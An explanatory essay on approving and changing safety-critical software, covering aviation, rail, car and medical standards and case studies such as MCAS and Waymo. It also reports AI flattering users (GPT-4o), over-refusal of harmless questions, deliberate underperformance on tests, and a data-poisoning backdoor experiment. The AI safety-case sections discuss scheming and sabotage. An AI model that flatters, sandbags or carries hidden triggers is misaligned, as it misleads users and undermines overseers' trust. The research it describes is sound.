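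A filter that blocks harmful requests usually blocks some harmless ones too. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter blocks 99% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it blocks 99 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones. A developer who tested it on equal numbers of each would find it 99% accurate and might not expect users to complain. Developers therefore need to measure both error rates and the mix of requests in real use.

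*Humanity's First Exam* contains only harmless questions, so every refusal is a mistake. Only Anthropic's models refused any. Claude Opus 5.5 refused in 1.6% of its answers, counting both the model's safety stops and blocks by content filters. If these refusals had counted as correct, its strict score would have been about four points higher.

A filter also lets through whatever its designers did not think of, and anyone or anything trying to get past it will tend to settle on the allowed request closest to the blocked one.

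### An instruction about goblins

The quickest way to patch a learned model is to add a sentence to the written instructions, often called a system prompt, that developers put in front of each conversation. Developers can change these instructions without retraining the model.

After releasing GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI found that ChatGPT was using the word "goblin" 175% more often than before. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response as it did in other responses. The cause was a reward used in training to encourage a nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin".

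OpenAI had applied this reward only to the Nerdy personality, but as mentions of creatures became more common in that personality's answers during training, they increased by almost the same proportion in answers without the personality. Some of the model's answers then became training data, which reinforced the habit.

OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction for that model in Codex, its programming tool. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction, which appeared twice, was never to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other animals or creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

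The instruction covers far more than the habit, and it relies on the model to determine which mentions are relevant, for example when a user is writing software for a pigeon club. It also didn't change the model's weights. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who wanted the model to mention the creatures again. The company's account gives no figures for how well the instruction works. A developer could measure this by running the same requests with and without it, then counting the unwanted mentions of goblins that remain and the relevant mentions of pigeons that are lost.

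### Changes that were fine separately

An update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025, made ChatGPT flatter its users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including new uses of customer feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been holding the flattery in check.

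In a hypothetical example, the main reward scores an honest answer 3 points above a flattering one, and two new rewards each score the flattering answer 2 points higher. Adding either new reward alone leaves the honest answer ahead by 1 point, but adding both puts the flattering answer ahead by 1. Testing the new rewards one at a time would miss this problem.

OpenAI tested the combined update, which generally did well on its prepared tests, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but none of the tests required before release measured flattery, so the company released it. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on the Sunday to reduce the harm, and on the Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

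In this early assessment of its own mistake, OpenAI says only that each change "may have played a part". It reports no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so the interaction is plausible but unproved.

Clarke and colleagues provide controlled evidence, though from much smaller models. They instructed a copy of the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German, for a user called Michael. A fresh copy trained on these lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the same model had written for other users without the instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German in 72% of tests that mentioned Michael, and never in the others. Adding the uninstructed lists had created a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a particular cue triggers.

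Longer training does not explain this. Training for the same number of steps on the 5,000 lists alone produced no German, and training on twenty times as many such lists produced at most 4%.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean data resolves an ambiguity. In the first batch, number lists and the name Michael always occur together, so the training could link German to either, and it tends to link it to the task. The clean lists show the same task without any German influence, which leaves the name. In their simplified model, when the clean examples match the task exactly, the share of the trait that comes through is:

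> L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + n))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples and n the number of clean ones. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the name. With a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 clean lists gives 1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or 76%. This is close to the measured result, but the constants were chosen only for illustration, so the match is a weak test of the formula.

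Developers sometimes train a model on bad examples together with an instruction that openly asks for the bad behaviour, hoping that the model will behave badly only when told to. A further experiment tested this with examples of an assistant gaming its grading criteria. With the instruction present, the model gave misaligned answers to 4.3% of unrelated questions before training, 6.7% after training on these examples alone, and 15.7% after training on a mix in which four-fifths of the examples were clean. Without the instruction, the rate hardly changed, so a test that omitted the instruction would have missed the increase.

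The researchers poisoned the data deliberately, and nobody knows how often something similar happens by accident in large models. But the result shows that a mixture of training data can be unsafe even when each batch has been approved separately. Patches A and B in the pump showed the same problem with approving changes separately.

### Rules and principles in training

Laboratories publish documents that describe how their models should behave. These can consist of specific rules ("do not mention goblins"), general principles ("do not flatter") or both. Rules are easier to check, because a program can count mentions of goblins, but principles cover cases that nobody foresaw.

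The GPT‑4o case shows that writing down a good principle does little by itself to make a model follow it. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged flattery. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explains that the company taught its models to apply such principles partly through users' ratings, and that the GPT‑4o update gave too much weight to short-term feedback. People often like being flattered, so the ratings rewarded flattery, and no required test checked whether the model followed the principle.

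Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, generally favours judgement over strict rules, with a few absolute prohibitions for the gravest dangers. It says that rules are more predictable and harder to argue a model out of, but that training on a narrow rule might also teach the model something unintended. For example, a model trained to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this isn't in the person's interest, might learn that it cares more about protecting itself from blame than about the person.

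That example is speculative, but the effects of narrow training often do spread. Clarke and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4.1 to name birds using 208 obsolete names from an 1838 book, and the model took on a broad nineteenth-century persona. In one of their own experiments, training on risky financial advice made a small model misaligned on every kind of prompt. References to goblins spread beyond the Nerdy personality in much the same way. A special-case rule in ordinary software handles one situation and leaves the general mechanism unchanged, but a rule taught by training can also change the model's behavior in other situations, however specific its wording.

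This counts against long lists of trained-in rules, but it supports principles less than it may seem to. Developers also teach principles through examples and rewards, which can just as easily fit something unintended. None of these experiments compared a model trained on rules with one trained on principles, which would be needed to settle the matter.

Developers can often enforce a precise rule with a runtime monitor instead of training the model to follow it. The pump's limit of 100,000 units belongs in such a monitor, which a hospital can adjust without retraining the model. "Do not flatter the patient" is too vague for a monitor to check, so developers have to train the model to follow it.

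## How safety-critical industries approve software

A regulator, such as the FAA in the United States or EASA in the European Union, must approve an airliner's design, including its software, before the airliner can carry passengers. No maker can test that software for long enough to show that it fails as rarely as an aircraft requires, so regulators judge mainly how the maker developed and checked it.

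### One function, from hazard to test

Approval begins with a hazard analysis. For the ground spoilers, the wing panels that opened too late at Warsaw, engineers list the ways the function can fail and what each failure would do to the aircraft. If the spoilers stay shut on landing, the aircraft needs more runway. If they open just after take-off, it may crash, and this worst case determines the software's *assurance level*. Rushby gives the levels under the 1992 standard DO-178B, with the number of objectives (things the maker has to demonstrate) at each:

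| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Target for failures this serious | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | catastrophic, preventing safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion hours | 66 |
| B | hazardous | 1 in 10 million hours | 65 |
| C | major | 1 in 100,000 hours | 57 |
| D | minor | may happen more often | 28 |

Level E is for software that cannot affect safety. The current version of the standard, DO-178C, dates from 2011 and keeps these levels.

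The spoiler software is Level A. Engineers write requirements for the whole system, then for the software, and then in enough detail for a programmer to work from. A simplified version of the last kind is:

> open the spoilers if (weight on left leg and weight on right leg) or (left wheels fast and right wheels fast)

Each requirement must trace forward to code and tests, and each piece of code must trace back to a requirement. If a reviewer finds a line of code that opens the spoilers during a maintenance check, someone must identify the requirement it implements or delete the line.

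Testers derive their tests from the requirements and include abnormal inputs, such as an impossible wheel speed. They then measure how much of the code the tests covered. If no test ran a piece of code, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there. Level A software must meet the strictest coverage measure, MC/DC. For the spoiler rule, this takes as few as five tests instead of all sixteen combinations.

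A program with this rule could pass every test and still behave as the A320 did at Warsaw, because DO-178C covers whether software meets its requirements. The people who analyse the hazards have to make sure the requirements suit a crosswind landing.

### Proof in place of tests

Checking avionics software can cost up to seven times as much as the rest of its development, according to *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy, Ledinot and colleagues, 2013). DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets makers replace some tests with proofs. A proof doesn't run the code, so there is no coverage to measure, and DO-333 has four other checks instead.

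For the spoilers, engineers would show that they had proved every requirement and that the proofs' assumptions, such as the range of a wheel-speed sensor, were justified. They would check that the requirements fix an output for every combination of inputs, and show that the output depends only on the inputs it should. They would also look by hand for code that matches no requirement, because a practical proof tool cannot find all of it. None of this would have caught the Warsaw problem, because the rule does fix an output for a landing on one leg.

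Airbus used proof instead of unit tests for parts of the critical software in the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport. During design, an engineer writes a precondition and a postcondition for each function, and a tool tries to prove that the C code satisfies them. Airbus also analyses the compiled code, in case the compiler has broken a proved property, and still tests timing and how the functions work together. Even with these extra steps, total effort fell, largely because the proofs are easy to rerun when the code changes.

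Dassault made a narrower use of formal verification on the flight-control software of its Falcon business jets. The software relies on a few hundred internal assumptions, mostly that some number stays within a range. Engineers used to check by hand that abnormal inputs could not violate them, which took about a person-month per release. Abstract interpretation now proves about 85% of the assumptions, and other proof tools handle the rest. Setting up the analysis also takes about a person-month, so Dassault saves no time on the first release and roughly a person-month on each later one. Both accounts come from people involved in the work, and only Dassault's includes figures.

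### A target that nobody measures

Rushby reproduces the calculation behind the one-in-a-billion target. Suppose an airline fleet has 100 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, for a total of about 10 million hours. Suppose also that each aircraft has ten subsystems, each with ten possible catastrophic failures. To keep the expected number of catastrophes over those 10 million hours to at most one, each of the 100 failures may occur no more than once in a billion hours.

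Testing cannot confirm such a rate, so DO-178C specifies work that should make the software correct. Rushby asks why the eight extra objectives at Level B should make failures a hundred times rarer than at Level C, and why adding MC/DC at Level A should make them a hundred times rarer again. Testers choose MC/DC tests to exercise the program's logic, not to represent real flights, so passing them gives no estimate of a failure rate. Littlewood's idea of a perfect program, described earlier, partly answers Rushby's question. More thorough work plausibly raises the chance that a program will never fail, which justifies the order of the levels but not the factor of a hundred between them.

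The best evidence for the standard is its record. Moy and colleagues wrote in 2013 that no deaths since DO-178B appeared in 1992 had been attributed to software that implemented its requirements incorrectly. This measure excludes deaths caused by wrong requirements. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. Neither crash would count, because the software did what its requirements specified.

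It is also hard to tell how much of the record is due to the standard. Aircraft have backup systems and trained crews, investigators study every crash, and nobody has developed the same avionics without the standard for comparison. The engineer Andy German reported in 2003 that static analysis of avionics code had shown no clear difference in fault rates between Levels A and B. Although the record is good evidence for aviation's methods as a whole, it is weak evidence for any single objective in the standard.

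### Other industries, other scales

IEC 61508, a general standard used in chemical plants and elsewhere, starts with how much a safety system must reduce a risk. If the pressure in a reactor rises dangerously once a year and the owner can tolerate one explosion in 5,000 years, the shutdown system may fail on at most one demand in 5,000. This requires *safety integrity level* 3 of 4, which covers rates from one failure in 1,000 demands to one in 10,000. By the rule of three, 15,000 representative tests without a failure would give 95% confidence that the system meets the requirement, so engineers can check it by testing. But for systems that work continuously, level 4 means less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. At that level, approval depends mainly on the development techniques that the standard recommends.

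Among safety-critical industries, railway signalling has made the most use of formal proof. In the *B method*, engineers first write an abstract model in which the safety rules are easy to state, such as the rule that a train may enter a section of track only if no other train is there. They then replace it with increasingly detailed models that include sensors and delays, proving at each step that the new model allows nothing the previous one ruled out. Finally, they translate the last model into code. Engineers used this method for the software that keeps driverless trains apart on line 14 of the Paris Métro, which opened in 1998. They proved about 27,800 statements, skipped unit tests for the proved code, and reported that later tests found no faults in it. The proofs still assume that the sensors detect every train.

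Under the car standard ISO 26262, engineers rate a failure from 1 to 3 for severity, from 1 to 4 for how often the car is in a situation where the failure matters, and from 1 to 3 for how hard it is for the driver to control. They then, in effect, add the ratings. A total of 10 requires the strictest level, D, and a total of 7 requires the mildest, A. Steering that jerks at speed might score 3 + 4 + 3 = 10. An equally severe and uncontrollable failure that matters only in a very rare situation scores 3 + 1 + 3 = 7.

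ISO 26262 covers faults. A second standard, ISO 21448, covers harm from a system that works as designed, such as a camera that cannot detect a pedestrian against a low sun. Engineers look for conditions that could lead to such harm, then improve the system or restrict where it may operate. The Warsaw accident also involved a system that worked as designed.

IEC 62304 (2006, amended in 2015) sorts medical software into three classes, depending on whether a failure could cause no injury, a minor injury, or a serious injury or death. Engineers assume the software will fail rather than estimating how likely that is. An infusion pump's software would be in the strictest class, but it could move to a lower one if the maker added a mechanical limiter that stopped any overdose regardless of what the software did.

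### Arguing that a system is safe

A maker can satisfy every objective in a standard without ever writing down why the result is safe. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace its formal use to the British nuclear industry in 1965. A small one for the pump might make the claim that no single infusion delivers more than 100,000 units. The argument is that this follows from three narrower claims:

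| Narrower claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The program never commands more than 100,000 units | proof of the 64-bit check | the compiler may have introduced a fault |
| The motor delivers what the program commands | 500 infusions into a measuring cylinder | a worn motor may deliver more |
| The drug flows only when the motor turns | design drawings | with the pump's door open, the bag may drain by gravity |

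Engineers call a doubt that could overturn the argument a *defeater*. The doubt about gravity is serious because neither the proof nor the motor tests cover it. The maker could add a clamp that closes when the door opens, test it and include the results in the safety case.

A safety case is reliable only if the people who write it look for reasons the system might be unsafe. On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably reached a hot pipe, a danger that had been in the design for decades. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had finished a safety case for the Nimrod the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who wrote it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for over thirty years, and had treated the exercise as paperwork. BAE Systems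 handed over its part of the work with about 40% of the hazards still marked "open".

Leveson considers this a weakness of the method as well as of the people. Engineers who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that supports that conclusion (*confirmation bias*), so Leveson wants them to try to show that it is unsafe. Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases", but according to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea.

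Defenders can reply that people can follow any method without thinking. A written argument at least gives a critic specific claims to attack, whereas a list of completed objectives leaves the reasoning unstated. Robin Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* goes further by making the search for doubts part of the safety case. Authors have to record each defeater and either answer it or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. Reviewers can write *counter-cases*, which argue that the system is unsafe. They also ask whether each piece of evidence would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. The pump's 500 infusions are weak evidence by this standard if every motor in the tests was new, because the results would have been the same even if worn motors deliver too much.

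This answers Leveson's objection only if the people looking for defeaters want to find them. A manufacturer about to miss a launch date may not, which is a good reason to have outsiders look.

### Standards for learned components

Tracing code to requirements does not work for a neural network, because no requirement corresponds to a particular weight, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Coverage, as described earlier, is little help either. Regulators therefore want evidence about the training too. EASA's guidance requires makers to show that the training data represents the conditions of use, to estimate how well the network will perform on new data, and to keep the network fixed once training ends. EASA will not initially accept learned components at Levels A or B.

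EASA is turning these ideas into rules. Its first proposal is dated 10 November 2025 (EASA, 2026). Comments closed in March 2026, and in September AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the agency had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation. In June, EASA also released draft guidance on systems that operate with no person present (EASA, 2026).

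The FAA has worked case by case. It agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to approve a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. The function is only Level D, because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice.

An international committee is writing a common standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Its first edition covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and do not change afterwards, and only up to Level C. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reports about 1,800 comments from the first ballot and a plan to publish in June 2026. That date has passed, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026.

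Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA thinks the draft focuses too much on the development process and too little on the finished network. The FAA wants makers to set and meet requirements for measurable properties, such as the expected error and how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. Measuring the failure rate is more realistic for Level C software than for Level A. Establishing the Level C target of one failure in 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 representative hours without a failure, which a good simulator might supply.

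For cars, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) describes properties of learned components that a maker can use in a safety argument. It is a specification, which ranks below a full standard, and ISO marked it for revision on 10 February 2026.

*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are not enough for self-driving cars. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (UL 4600, 2023) requires a full safety case for such vehicles. It lists topics that the case has to address and states that the lists are incomplete. The third edition, released in March 2023 with updates for driverless lorries (UL, 2023), was still the latest in June 2026.

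### Safety cases for frontier AI models

Developers of the most capable AI models, often called frontier models, have borrowed the safety case from these industries. In 2025 Google DeepMind published one to argue that its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by *scheming*, or secretly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that a scheming model would need both to hide its actions as well as the most skilled people can and to understand its own situation. Its tests suggested that Gemini lacked both abilities, and lacking either would be enough for the argument to hold.

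In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Stephen Barrett, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues describe their review, which used Assurance 2.0 and took about four person-months. Following Leveson's advice, they tried to show that the model was unsafe to deploy. They praised the clarity of the argument but found that it never defined "severe harm". It also didn't specify whether "the model" included tools and memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

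The reviewers also disputed that causing severe harm takes great skill at hiding. CrowdStrike's faulty update caused damage without anyone hiding anything, because the company had privileged access to its customers' machines and its ordinary checks failed. Their other example is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost over $460 million in 2012 when faulty software sent millions of orders in 45 minutes. That loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but CrowdStrike's damage was well above it. Both were accidents, so they don't show how often deliberate sabotage would get past the same checks.

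The reviewers judged the tests to be moderate evidence that Gemini does badly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacks the abilities in real use, since it might, for instance, have done badly on purpose. The reviewers held the case to the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it to make such a decision or meant it as research.

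Feakins and colleagues complain more broadly that most safety cases for frontier models start when the model is finished. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, not merely because test aircraft didn't crash. AI developers could document their training decisions in the same way. But engineers understand what makes an engine safe much better than anyone understands which training decisions make a model safe, so for now the documents would be weaker evidence.

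Anthropic publishes similar arguments as risk reports, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several. In the first, from summer 2025, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by two Claude models was very low but not negligible, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research. It based this partly on a survey of its staff. METR (2026) found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but agreed with it because of other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model.

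Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes a more elaborate argument about misaligned models. Its eight main claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would weaken both claims. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but removed nothing.

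METR has since had much better access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. METR used this access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

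Readers cannot check all of METR's reasoning in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Passengers cannot read most of an aircraft's certification file either, but the FAA can refuse to let the aircraft fly, while METR can only publish its disagreement.

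## How approved software is changed

Approval covers one version of a program, but repeating every test and analysis after each change would delay fixes for known faults by years. Engineers therefore use *change-impact analysis* to try to work out which parts of the old evidence still hold.

### Tracing what a change touches

Suppose nurses want to set the pump's rate in tenths of a unit. A programmer changes one line so that the keypad stores 12.5 units a minute as 125. An engineer then lists everything that reads the stored rate. The dose check would calculate ten times the true dose and reject some safe infusions. The motor would run ten times too fast on the infusions that the check allows. The blocked-line alarm would stay silent because it would compare the flow with the same wrong rate. All of this code needs correcting, even though nobody edited it, and every test and proof that concerns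 it needs repeating. The tests of the screen's brightness are unaffected. The engineer also checks less visible effects, such as whether the new code needs more time or memory, or a newer compiler.

An engineer who only follows the data through the code can miss new hazards. The change lets nurses enter a decimal point for the first time, so a nurse who misses the decimal key will type 125 instead of 12.5. If the total stays below 100,000 units, the pump will then deliver ten times the intended dose. To find this error, the engineer has to go back to the hazard analysis and look for new ways a patient could be harmed.

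Regulators ask for less evidence when a change is minor. American aviation rules define a minor change as one with no appreciable effect on the aircraft's weight, strength, reliability, operation or other characteristics that affect airworthiness. But the maker has to classify the change before doing most of the analysis that would show whether the classification is right. The number of altered lines doesn't show whether a change is minor, since the keypad change was a single line.

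Minor changes also add up. If the pump's maker raises the maximum rate by 10% ten times, each version is close to the one before, but the last allows 2.6 times the approved rate. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, therefore tells makers to compare a new version with the last one it cleared, not just the last one they shipped.

### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

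The 737 MAX's engines are larger than those of earlier 737s and mounted further forward, so they tend to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added a software function called MCAS, which tilts the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. In its first design, MCAS acted only in sharp turns at high speed, which airline pilots hardly ever fly. To activate, it needed both a high g-force and a high reading from an angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle at which the wing meets the air. It could move the tail at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic.

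In 2016, after test flights showed poor handling near a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low-speed flight. The tail has to move further to have the same effect at low speed, so Boeing raised the limit on its movement to 2.5 degrees. Boeing also dropped the requirement for a high g-force, because a slow stall doesn't involve one, and a single faulty sensor could now trigger MCAS. If the pilots corrected the tail's position and the sensor's reading was still high, MCAS would act again five seconds later.

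MCAS kept its "major" rating after it was changed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators, reported in 2019 that documents submitted for certification had not kept up with the changes. The rating also relied on pilots recognising an unwanted activation and correcting it within seconds. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, found that Boeing's simulator tests of this reproduced the tail movement but not the alarms that a failed sensor also sets off. The FAA staff who decided what pilots had to learn didn't know that MCAS now worked at low speed. Boeing admitted in a 2021 criminal settlement that two of its pilots had deceived them about this.

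On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with one sensor reading about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the crew countered it more than twenty times before losing control. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019 after a similar sensor failure.

MCAS did what Boeing had specified for a high reading, so neither testing the software against its requirements nor proving that it met them could have prevented this. An impact analysis that went back to the hazards might have, because it would have covered what happens when one sensor fails now that the tail moves four times as far and keeps moving. A simulator session with every alarm sounding would then have shown whether crews could cope. A proof tool would have been useful only if someone had added the requirement that no single sensor failure may push the nose down further than the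 pilots can counter. The revised MCAS is built around that idea. It compares both sensors, acts once per event and leaves the pilots enough control to overcome it.

### The A320's return to older software

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet between Cancún and Newark when its nose dropped without a command from the pilots. The aircraft lost about 100 feet and 22 people suffered minor injuries, according to NTSB text republished by NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website. The French investigators' notice, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, adds that the dive lasted four to five seconds and probably happened as control switched between the aircraft's two elevator aileron computers (ELACs).

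Those computers ran a recent software version, L104. The update was designed to protect against loss of control in flight, according to a headline from the aviation news site FlightGlobal, linked in the safety engineers' email discussion *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset* reports that Airbus concluded one type of ELAC running L104 was vulnerable to solar flares. On 28 November, Airbus told airlines to go back to the previous version, L103+. Regulators made this compulsory before the next passenger flight, because in the worst case an unwanted elevator movement could overload the airframe.

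The A320 flight controls issue affected about 6,000 aircraft. Airlines could reload the earlier software on newer aircraft between flights, but older aircraft needed different hardware, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue*. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimates three hours' work on each of about 550 American aircraft.

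A change to software can make a computer more sensitive to radiation. A particle from space can flip one binary digit in a memory chip, and a single flip could change the pump's stored limit from 100,000 to 1,148,576. The proof of the dose check does not rule this out, because it assumes that memory keeps what the program writes there. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) describes a defence used in the A380's landing gear software, which Daniels worked on. The program kept three copies of each critical value, one of them with every digit inverted. If a particle damaged one copy, the program could detect this and restore it from the other two. A new version that adds a critical value without such protection is more vulnerable than the old one on the same hardware.

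Daniels, who helped write DO-178C, suspects that something like this happened with L104, and that the aircraft's other computers did not cross-check its new functions. Daniels calls this a guess, and little evidence has come out since to test it. In July 2026, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) replaced the emergency order and allowed ELACs newer than L103+, but still described the malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor". The NTSB has not announced a cause. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports that passengers suing the two companies dispute the radiation explanation and allege that JetBlue knew of a recurring fault during switchovers. Both explanations could be partly right, since corrupted data might cause a switchover.

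If radiation was the cause, ordinary tests would probably have missed the fault, because digits seldom flip on a test bench. Testers can flip them on purpose while the software runs, a technique called *fault injection*. An impact analysis could have listed every new critical value in L104 and checked how the software protected it. A proof would have needed a model in which any digit of memory can change at any moment. Regulators had published guidance on radiation years earlier, so engineers didn't have to think of the requirement themselves, as they did with MCAS.

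### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo's driverless cars did this, but they also followed a rule against holding up "priority vehicles", which include school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, cars waiting for a school bus then sometimes calculated that they were blocking it or another priority vehicle, and drove on. The problem arose only when the new predictions were combined with the old rule, much as with patches A and B in the pump.

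The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On 22 September in Atlanta, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus, then drove round the front of it and down its left side, past the extended stop arm, while students were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo identified the cause that month and installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions. On 10 December it formally recalled 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix.

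School officials in Austin reported at least three more violations after 17 November, according to The Washington Times (2025). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused a request from the Texas authorities to suspend service around schools, saying it believed the fixes were sufficient. In all, Austin's school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools documented six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

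One later case had a different cause. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

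On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether Waymo's software fix was adequate, because most of the school bus incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The inquiry is still open, and the total number of incidents is confidential.

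The fact that most of the violations came after the fix is weaker evidence against it than it seems, because the fault was widespread for about two months before the fix and about eight months of school have passed since. If the fix had halved the monthly number of violations, and NHTSA had counted them all, two-thirds would still have come afterwards. But people expect a recall to do more than halve the number of violations.

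Testing could well have caught the original fault. The law set a clear requirement for the cars, and a simulation in which the car approaches a bus with its stop arm out from many angles is an easy regression test to run on every release. Impact analysis should have shown that the priority-vehicle rule used the new predictions. A proof could have covered the narrow claim that the car never moves while its software registers an extended stop arm. None of these methods would have prevented the January incident unless someone had also specified what the car should do when a remote assistant gives a wrong answer.

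### Approving changes before they happen

A maker that retrains a medical AI system every few months can't wait for a full review each time. A 2022 law gave the FDA explicit power to approve future changes together with the device, through a *predetermined change control plan*. Under the FDA's guidance, a plan describes each intended change, explains how the maker will carry it out and test it, and assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might affect one another.

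For the network that replaced the pump's dose check, a plan might allow retraining every quarter on pharmacists' recent decisions. It would specify where the data come from, keep the test cases out of training, and leave the network's inputs and purpose unchanged. It might also require the retrained network to refuse all 3,000 test overdoses. By the rule of three, a pass gives 95% confidence that the network misses fewer than one overdose in 1,000, provided the test cases resemble real ones. If the network fails, the maker can't release it under the plan. If the FDA approved the network for adults, extending it to children would also fall outside the plan and need a new application.

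The plan should also limit the number of attempts. A network that misses one overdose in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing a test on 3,000 fresh cases. If the maker trains ten such networks and tests each on a new set of 3,000, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

In February 2020, before the law changed, the FDA authorised Caption Guidance with a plan of this kind. The software helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA has since authorised plans for other devices. These authorisations show that makers can write plans the FDA accepts, but not how often makers use them or whether the resulting updates have helped patients.

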